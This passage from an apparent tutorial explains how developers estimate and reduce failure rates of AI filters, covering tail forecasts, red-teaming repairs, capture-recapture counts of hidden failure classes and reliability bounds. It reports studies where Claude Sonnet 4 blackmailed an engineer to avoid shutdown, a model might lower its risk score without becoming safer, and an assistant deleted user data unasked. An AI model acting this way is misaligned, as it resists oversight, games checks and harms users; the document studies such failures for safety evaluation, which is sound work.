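Jones and colleagues tested such choices with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku as the generators, assuming Sonnet cost 10 to 100 times as much as Haiku. Across 223 combinations of sample size, budget and price, the forecast picked the better generator 63 percent of the time. Always picking the generator that was better more often would have been right 54 percent of the time. When the two generators' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79 percent of the time.

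That is a modest improvement. The 223 combinations reuse the same queries, so they provide less evidence than 223 separate tests would. The comparison is also based only on the single worst input and doesn't measure how many kinds of failure each generator finds.

### Where the errors come from

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out mathematically why these forecasts are inaccurate. They split the error into parts caused by noise in the ranks, curvature in the tail, and rare kinds of input missing from the test set. The remaining error is usually small, except when the scores have a heavy tail or an upper limit.

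Rank noise arises because the developer doesn't know how rare the highest score is. The developer treats the highest of 1,000 scores as about a 1-in-1,000 score, but by luck it might come from a 1-in-300 message or a 1-in-5,000 one. Up to a scaling factor, this noise has the same distribution for every model. It pushes the forecast upwards on average. With ten points and a hundredfold extrapolation, a forecast meant for 100,000 emergencies is on average about right for 460,000. Schwarzer and Niekum derive corrections that remove this bias but not the noise.

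The noise in the forecast is large even when the tail is perfectly straight. For a twentyfold extrapolation, the standard deviation is about three times the amount the score rises each time inputs become 2.7 times as rare. In the filter example, the forecast for the worst of 20,000 emergencies is 0.004, and an error of one standard deviation would change it to about 0.0001 or 0.04.

The forecast is too high if the tail thins out faster than the fitted straight line, and too low if it thins out more slowly. Fitting the line to more than ten scores reduces the noise but brings in less extreme inputs, where the slope may be different.

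The forecast will be too low if the sample misses a kind of input that the filter fails on. About two of the filter's 10,000 daily emergencies arrive in rhyming verse. A random sample of 1,000 emergencies has an 82 percent chance of containing none, and extending the line would then give a value of 0.002 for the day's worst emergency. If the filter still misses verse every time, the true value is 1. Fitting the ten highest scores differently would not help, because they contain no information about verse.

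Schwarzer and Niekum also tested the forecast on real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. The score was based on the probability that a model begins its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low at some deployment sizes for each of the eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. At the worst size for each model, the true highest probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently better or worse.

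These forecasts started from only 44 prompts, so the ten highest scores made up nearly a quarter of the sample, too large a share to represent the tail well. Another of their tests used a similar score for the smallest Qwen3 model and extrapolated tenfold. On average, the forecast was too low with 1,000 prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. With 5,000 prompts, it was also too high on average for three of four other scores, including reply length. The result for the eleven models therefore shows that the forecast can be badly wrong on real prompts, but not that it is usually too low.

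### Training a model so that the forecast works

Schwarzer and Niekum's solution is to change the model instead of the forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. They forecast the highest scores in the deployment from those in the test set, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast error.

A model can also become more predictable by getting worse. In an early experiment, a language model had to keep a password secret. Training cut the squared forecast error from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore blocks any adjustment aimed at raising an input's risk score.

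With this safeguard and a new random split at every step, the squared error on passwords the model had not trained on fell by a factor of about 60. The typical forecast probability went from being off by a factor of about 57 to being off by a factor of less than 2. Correcting the forecasts afterwards, or training the model only to leak less, each reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6.

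This result is less useful to a developer than it sounds. Both the new method and ordinary safety training lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude. At probabilities that low, a forecast could be wrong by a factor of a billion without affecting any decision. In a second setting, where a program had to cross a grid without stepping on traps, the new method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14 and ordinary training reduced it by a factor of 15. The new method did better only after a further correction to both sets of forecasts, when its factor was 52 and ordinary training's was 26.

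In the first attempt at training on the toxic prompts, the penalty meant to preserve the model's normal behaviour applied to the wrong part of the reply, and the trained models answered ordinary questions mostly with asterisks. A gentler version kept nearly all the replies normal, reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 overall, and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. This result is the most relevant to a deployed model because the probabilities remained high enough to matter. But in each of the 40 sets, at least one prompt became riskier, in the worst case by a factor of about ten.

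A model might also learn to lower its score without becoming safer. The password score covers only the first token of the reply, so the model could have learned to leak the password later. To check, Schwarzer and Niekum had a larger model write 8,064 replies of up to 64 tokens before training and another 8,064 afterwards. The password appeared in 388 of the earlier replies and in none of the later ones, though this check would miss a leak after the 64th token.

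The largest model trained this way had 8 billion parameters. The training requires scores for a set of inputs as large as the simulated deployment, and it can prepare the model only for the kinds of input in that set. If the set contains emergencies described in verse, the developer already knows about the problem and can fix it directly. The method makes more sense for a developer who expects to need many forecasts from small samples, such as one for each new customer.

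### Forecasts from generated boundary inputs

If the developer fits the line to generated boundary inputs, it forecasts the worst scores among more inputs from the same generator. Jones and colleagues' tests have the same limit, since models wrote all their queries and system prompts. Jones and colleagues showed that the worst of 1,000 generated queries can help predict the worst of 90,000 from the same source, but they didn't test whether it predicts the worst query that people will send.

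Like the singleton share, a forecast about a frozen generator can still help the developer decide whether to keep the generator running. The developer should fit the line before filtering the batch, because filtering can remove the highest scores.

Near-copies distort the line as well. Suppose the ten highest scores come from ten paraphrases of one message, with probabilities between 0.10 and 0.12. The scores are so close together that the line forecasts only about 0.17 for a hundred times as many inputs. The developer should keep one message from each group of paraphrases and count the groups instead of the messages. People should also reread the ten highest-scoring messages, because a harmless message with the wrong label can easily end up among them.

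Pooling generated and real inputs gives more high scores, but it can make the forecast much too high. Suppose the developer adds 1,000 boundary inputs to the 1,000 real emergencies, and ten of the generated ones have probabilities between 0.1 and 0.5. Those ten determine the whole line, and the forecast for a day's worst emergency jumps from 0.002 to about 0.74. The forecast is calculated as if users sent one such message for every 200 emergencies, when they might send one in a million or none at all.

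Generated inputs can improve a forecast about real traffic if they are counted at the frequency with which such messages actually occur. When the developer knows how common a kind of message is, the simplest method is to leave that kind out of the line and forecast it separately. For poems, the developer can count how many appear in the log and run the filter on generated ones to estimate roughly how often it misses them. The forecast for the day's worst message is then the higher of two values, the one from the line for other emergencies and the one for poems.

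The developer can also use the generated failures to choose strata in the real log, as for the overall failure rate. The same formula estimates $S(\psi)$ if the developer counts messages that score above $\psi$ instead of failures, and the line is then fitted to these shares instead of the simple ranks. In the earlier example, messages in unusual formats made up 0.1 percent of the traffic. Each of 1,000 messages sampled from that stratum then stands for one message in a million, so the developer can see much further into the tail before extrapolating. Each of the 20,000 clear messages stands for about one in 20,000, so a single risky one among them could still move the line a long way. Neither Jones and colleagues nor Schwarzer and Niekum tested a weighted line like this, so a developer should first try it on old traffic where the answer is known.

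Even without any weights, generated inputs can show that a line is wrong. If the line predicts that the worst emergency in 100 days will have a $p$ of 0.065, but the generator quickly produces a believable message with a $p$ of 0.9, the real sample may lack that kind of message. The developer can search the log for similar messages. If they appear more than about once in 100 days, the forecast was too low.

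## What remains after the found failures are fixed

Every estimate so far describes one version of the filter. When the developer retrains it on the failures the tests found, users get a different filter, whose failure rate could be lower, about the same or higher.

Retraining can change answers unrelated to the repair. *A Semantic-based Optimization Approach for Repairing LLMs* (2025) describes a code-writing model that had to write a command to submit a job to a computing cluster. The model wrote "script" where it should have written "job". Two repair methods corrected that token, but both repaired models then wrote "job" earlier in the command, where it didn't belong.

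The developer can't estimate the new failure rate from the old failures either. Suppose the developer ran each message once and collected 100 failures. The filter always misses 60 of those messages and misses the other 40 half the time. Running the 100 messages again without repairing anything would give about 80 failures, which looks like an improvement. The count means even less after retraining on those messages, because the filter may have learned the right answers to them and little else.

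Williams and colleagues compared failure rates in real use with results on this kind of set, using OpenAI's collections of real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. In the 13 cases where a failure rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, results on these prompts predicted the direction of change correctly in 7, about as well as chance. Replaying a random sample of conversations predicted it correctly in 12. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, for example, failures involving violent wrongdoing fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 replies in real use but rose from 1.8 to 4.1 percent on the collected prompts.

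The developer should therefore work in this order:

1. Repair the failures, keeping some examples of each class out of the training data.
2. Rerun the old set, several times per message, to check for regressions (errors on messages that the filter used to handle correctly).
3. Freeze the filter and estimate its failure rate on a fresh random sample, which nobody has used for training or for choosing between versions.

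If the developer repairs failures found in the fresh sample, that sample becomes part of the old set, and the developer needs another fresh sample for the next estimate.

The old set should include many harmless messages. A filter that forwards every message to the human responders misses nothing, so retraining can reduce misses simply by making the filter more cautious. The developer has to count how many harmless messages reach the responders before and after each repair.

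### Does a repair remove the class or only the examples?

After the developer trains the filter on 200 emergencies in rhyming verse, rerunning those poems won't show whether the filter can now handle verse in general. *CART* (2026), a study of automated red-teaming, found that models often looked safe when existing test cases were replayed word for word, but that variants of the same cases usually produced more failures. The gap was largest where the original wording had produced almost no failures.

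Recent experiments with training on failures have had mixed results. In *ProbeLLM* (2026), this training improved two models' scores on a set of error-prone questions, and most of the gain came from the first 150 to 200 examples. With more examples, the scores dropped slightly, possibly because many of the added examples repeated the same few problems. Scores on general questions stayed about the same.

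*ARES* (2026) reports a much larger effect. Its red-teaming succeeded 63.5 percent of the time against the original model and 4.3 percent after the repair. The remaining failures mostly involved more complex reasoning or requests where people could disagree about what counts as harmful, and trying to remove them tends to make a model refuse too much. The drop is too large to come from memorised examples alone, but it measures only one search's success rate. A different search might do better, as CoDev did on the model that AdaTest had already debugged.

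The most detailed evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), in which Anthropic tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from doing things like blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The tests gave the model a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the assistant's answers in the training data also explained the values behind its choice, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1 percent.

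However, training on scenarios like the test did not reduce bad behaviour on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider this risky, because the test stops detecting a problem that the model still has. They got the same improvement on the test from a set of conversations about one twenty-eighth the size, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. These conversations looked much less like the test, but the model trained on them also did better on the broader audit.

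Kutasov and colleagues still think direct training makes sense for a narrow problem, such as one particular jailbreak. Rhyming verse may be that kind of problem. But if the filter misses verse because it classifies any playful message as a joke, it could still miss "Dad's out cold lol" after being trained on poems.

Other work at OpenAI gives mixed evidence on how far such fixes carry over to new situations. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training models on stories about AI systems that behave well or badly. The effect was clear on questions close to the stories, inconsistent in ordinary chat and absent on average when the models worked as agents. These stories weren't repairs of known failures, but the experiment shows how quickly a training effect can weaken as situations become less like the training data. OpenAI also turned incidents with a long-running agent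 into tests, and reports that improving on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use. But it rebuilt its monitoring and changed the model's training as well, so it is hard to tell how much each step helped.

Variety in the training data seems to help. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) warn in *GPT-Red* that models quickly overfit to the patterns in a small set of attacks. They found that training against an attacker that keeps learning improved robustness on held-out tests.

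The developer can check a repair by splitting each class before training. For verse, the filter might be trained on limericks and tested on sonnets, preferably written by a different generator. The test also needs harmless poems, in case the filter has learned to flag anything that rhymes. Passing would show that the repair works beyond its training examples, but would give little evidence about the overall failure rate. In the injury-filter study, training on attacks doubled the time a new attack took but did not measurably change the miss rate on ordinary stories.

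### Estimating how many classes are still hidden

The overlap between two searches gives a rough estimate of how many failure classes neither has found. Suppose that after several more months the boundary generator has found 40 classes and the red team 30, with 12 on both lists. Together they have found 58 distinct classes.

Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture for the same problem with animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see what share of a second catch carries marks. Here the generator found 12 of the red team's 30 classes, or 40 percent. If the red team's classes are a fair sample of all classes, the generator has found about 40 percent of the total, so the total is about 40/0.4 = 100. In general, with $n_1$ and $n_2$ classes on the two lists and $m$ on both,

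$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

This tends to be slightly too high when the overlap is small. The usual correction is

$$\hat N = \frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m+1}-1 = \frac{41\times 31}{13}-1 \approx 97.$$

Both formulas give an estimate of about 40 classes still hidden. But with only 12 shared classes, a rough 95 percent interval for the total is 65 to 129, even if the method's assumptions hold.

They probably don't. Let $a_c$ be the chance that the generator finds class $c$ and $b_c$ the chance that the red team does, with averages $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ over all $N$ classes. If the two teams work separately, the expected overlap is $N(\bar a\,\bar b + \mathrm{cov}(a,b))$, so the first formula gives approximately

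$$\hat N \approx \frac{N}{1+\mathrm{cov}(a,b)/(\bar a\,\bar b)}.$$

When both searches tend to find the same easy classes, the covariance is positive and the estimate is too low. Suppose there are 200 classes, of which 50 are easy. The generator finds 30 easy classes and 10 hard ones, and the red team finds 20 easy and 10 hard. By chance they would share about 13, which gives an estimate of about 95, less than half the true number.

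When the searches focus on different areas, the covariance is negative and the estimate is too high. Suppose there are only 70 classes, 35 near the policy line and 35 in unusual formats. The generator finds 30 near the policy line and 10 in unusual formats, while the red team finds 6 and 24. About 12 classes would turn up in both searches, giving an estimate of 100 instead of 70.

Boundary generation and red-teaming probably differ in this second way, since one works outwards from the guidelines and the other looks for surprises. But both find common, obvious failures more easily than obscure ones, and the three counts don't show which effect is larger. Estimating policy-line and unusual-format classes separately would remove the error in the 70-class example, though each estimate would rest on only five to seven shared classes. The estimate also leaves out classes that neither search could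 ever find.

Even a correct count of the hidden classes wouldn't give their failure rate, which also depends on how often each class causes a miss. If each of the filter's 40 hidden classes caused one miss a day, together they would add 4 misses per million messages. At 20 misses a day each, they would add 80 per million, more than the filter's total failure rate before the repairs.

### From a number of faults to a failure rate

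A developer who knows the number of faults and how much representative use the system has been through can at least put an upper limit on the failure rate. Bishop and Bloomfield derived such a limit for conventional software in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*. A fault that often causes failures will soon show up and be removed, while one that survives a long test probably causes failures too rarely to add much to the rate. The worst case is a fault that causes failures at a rate between these extremes.

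Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, gives the version for separate tests. Suppose a fault makes the program fail on a random query with probability $\lambda$, and the developer removes it as soon as it does. It survives $T$ queries with probability $(1-\lambda)^T$, so its expected contribution to the failure rate afterwards is

$$\lambda(1-\lambda)^T.$$

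The derivative with respect to $\lambda$ is zero at $\lambda = 1/(T+1)$. Putting that value back in gives

$$\frac{1}{T+1}\left(\frac{T}{T+1}\right)^{T} = \frac{1}{T}\left(1-\frac{1}{T+1}\right)^{T+1} < \frac{1}{eT},$$

because $(1-1/k)^k$ is always below $1/e$. This holds whatever the fault's own failure rate is. With $N$ faults at the start, the expected failure rate after $T$ queries is therefore below

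$$\frac{N}{eT}.$$

If the filter started with 97 faults and processed 300,000 representative messages, with a repair after every failure, the bound is $97/(2.718\times 300{,}000)$, or about 1.2 in 10,000. A fresh sample of 300,000 messages without a failure would give a limit of 1 in 100,000 by the rule of three.

| | Fresh sample with no failures | Bishop and Bloomfield's bound |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | 1 in 100,000 | 1.2 in 10,000 |
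| Misses a day at that limit | 100 | about 1,200 |
| Meaning of the limit | 95 percent confidence for this filter | Average over many such tests |
| Filter during the test | Unchanged | Repaired after each failure |
| Failures allowed | None | Any number |
| Number of faults at the start | Not needed | Must be known |
| Effect of a repair | Not relevant | Removes one fault and changes nothing else |

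Both limits are also valid only if readers recognise every failure and future traffic resembles the test. The 2,000 boundary inputs and the red team's attempts don't count towards $T$, because users don't send messages in those proportions. Bishop gives the example of a small program with two equal branches. If testers send 99 percent of their inputs down one branch and users' inputs then split evenly between the two, the average bound rises 17-fold.

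Citing the bound of 1.2 in 10,000 would make the filter look worse than it did before any repairs, when the failure rate estimated from the random sample was 5 in 100,000. The bound is this high because the formula allows for 97 faults that each cause a failure once in 300,000 messages. Together, those faults would have produced a much higher initial failure rate than anyone observed.

Bishop and Bloomfield suggest a tighter version that uses the initial failure rate. The filter's worst case is then that all 97 faults contribute equally to its failure rate of 5 in 100,000. Each would appear about once in 2 million messages, so a test of 300,000 would reveal about 14 of them, and fixing those would lower the rate only to 4.3 in 100,000. The actual sample is more encouraging, because nine of its 15 failures involved the same phrase. If repairs removed exactly the failure classes that appeared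 and changed nothing else, the remaining rate would be about 2 in 100,000 by the singleton estimate.

Tests on conventional software broadly support the original bound. In one experiment with 31 known faults and a stable mix of random inputs, most times between failures were at least as long as the bound predicts. The one that fell far short came from a fault introduced by a correction. Field data from telephone switches mostly fitted too, with dips when engineers installed switches at new sites. But Bishop and Bloomfield set the number of faults after the testing, using the known total for the experiment and 1.5 times the known total for the switches. A developer who needs the bound in advance has only an estimate, such as the 97, and if the true number is 200, the bound doubles.

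### What counts as a fault in a retrained model

In a conventional program, a programmer can usually find and change the lines that cause a failure, but nobody can point to the part of the filter that misses verse. "The verse fault" is only a name for a group of similar misses. Since the bound is proportional to $N$, it depends on how finely people divide the misses into groups, as the singleton estimate does.

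Removal is just as hard to define. If retraining cuts the miss rate on verse from 100 to 10 percent, the class is smaller but still exists. Bishop and Bloomfield account for slow repairs by assuming that each fault must cause $d$ failures before anyone fixes it, which multiplies the bound by $d$. With three failures per repair, the filter's bound would rise to 3.6 in 10,000.

They also consider repairs that introduce new faults. A new fault's contribution depends on how much use the program has had since the repair, so it matters little after a long period without further changes. That is reassuring when each repair touches a few lines of a program, but retraining changes many of the filter's weights at once and could alter its answers to any message. In the worst case, the developer would have to restart the query count at zero after every retraining, with an unknown number of faults in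 the filter.

For a retrained model, then, the bound is at best a planning aid. It fits better when the repair is ordinary code outside the model, such as a rule that forwards every message containing "won't wake up". That rule definitely removes the misses it covers and doesn't change the model's other answers, but it also forwards harmless messages such as "The baby won't wake up till six, so come over."

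### Watching real traffic

A developer who finds no failures before release still has to sample afterwards. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a given kind of failure often varied more within a single release than between that release and the next, although updates to the model's instructions may explain some of the variation.

Suppose the company labels 10,000 random messages a day, or 300,000 a month. If the repaired filter misses 5 in a million, the sample should contain one or two failures a month, and five or more in only about 2 percent of months. If the rate returns to 5 in 100,000, the sample will almost certainly contain at least five, so five failures in a month would be a sensible threshold for an alarm.

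Random sampling finds new kinds of failure slowly, so developers also search for signs of trouble. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses language models to look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user becomes more upset, judge whether the assistant caused it, and group similar cases. In one conversation, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data. Without checking what the user meant, the assistant wrote one that deleted entire rows. The mistake became clear only when the user complained about the lost data.

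Searching for conversations in which the user's mood worsened doesn't require a list of known failures, so it can help find failures that testing missed. But these conversations were only about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules. If a failure occurs in 5 of every 100,000 conversations, doubling the rate still means reading an average of 10,000 conversations to find one case, so the model that judges the conversations has to do most of the filtering.

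Follow-up messages from the emergency filter's users might be a stronger signal. A second message such as "why has nobody rung me back??" is a good reason to reread the first. But some of the worst misses won't be followed by a second message, so the random sample has to continue alongside the search.

### When to stop, and what to report

The developer needs to set a tolerance before the final test begins. Suppose the company will accept at most 1 miss in 100,000 messages, which is 100 misses a day, or 1 in every 100 emergencies. Testing should continue until the upper limit on the miss rate, not just the estimate, falls below that tolerance, as Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas recommend.

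Repeated attempts complicate this. A filter with a failure rate exactly at the tolerance has a 5 percent chance of getting through 300,000 messages without a failure. If the developer retrains it ten times without making it any better and draws a new sample each time, the chance of at least one clean result is 40 percent. One solution is to make each attempt stricter than the last, so that the chances of a wrong pass add up to no more than 5 percent:

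| Attempt | Accepted chance of a wrong pass | Messages needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 369,000 |
| 2 | 1.25% | 438,000 |
| 3 | 0.625% | 508,000 |

The rule is then to release the filter if it has no serious regression on the old set, doesn't overload the responders with harmless messages, and misses nothing in the fresh sample. If it misses anything, the developer repairs the filter and moves to the next row.

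Even a filter that fails half as often as the tolerance allows would meet this rule on the first attempt only 16 percent of the time. Allowing up to three failures in 877,000 messages would give the same protection and raise that chance to 36 percent, but the developer has to choose between the two plans before seeing any results. At two readings per message and 12 cents per reading, the first attempt costs about $89,000 under the stricter plan and about $210,000 under the three-failure plan.

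Williams and colleagues' claim about new kinds of failure in GPT-5.4 is a good model for the report. They committed in advance to a threshold of 0.00286 percent of replies. A kind of failure that common should appear about 20 times in their sample of roughly 700,000, and has only a 0.5 percent chance of appearing fewer than ten times. They found no new kind, and they stated that their conclusion assumes that at most ten new kinds exist and that the audit catches any kind that appears at least ten times. The assumption about the audit is weaker, because they could check it against only one new kind, calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

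If the first attempt at the test finds no missed emergencies, the tester could honestly write: "Version 12 of the filter missed no emergency that our readers recognised in 369,000 messages drawn at random from March's traffic. If the readers overlooked none, and future traffic and the live system match the test, we are 97.5 percent confident that this version misses fewer than 1 in 100,000 messages, or fewer than 100 a day." The tester should add that the company has fixed 58 known kinds of failure, that dozens more may exist, and that the figure applies only until the next retraining.
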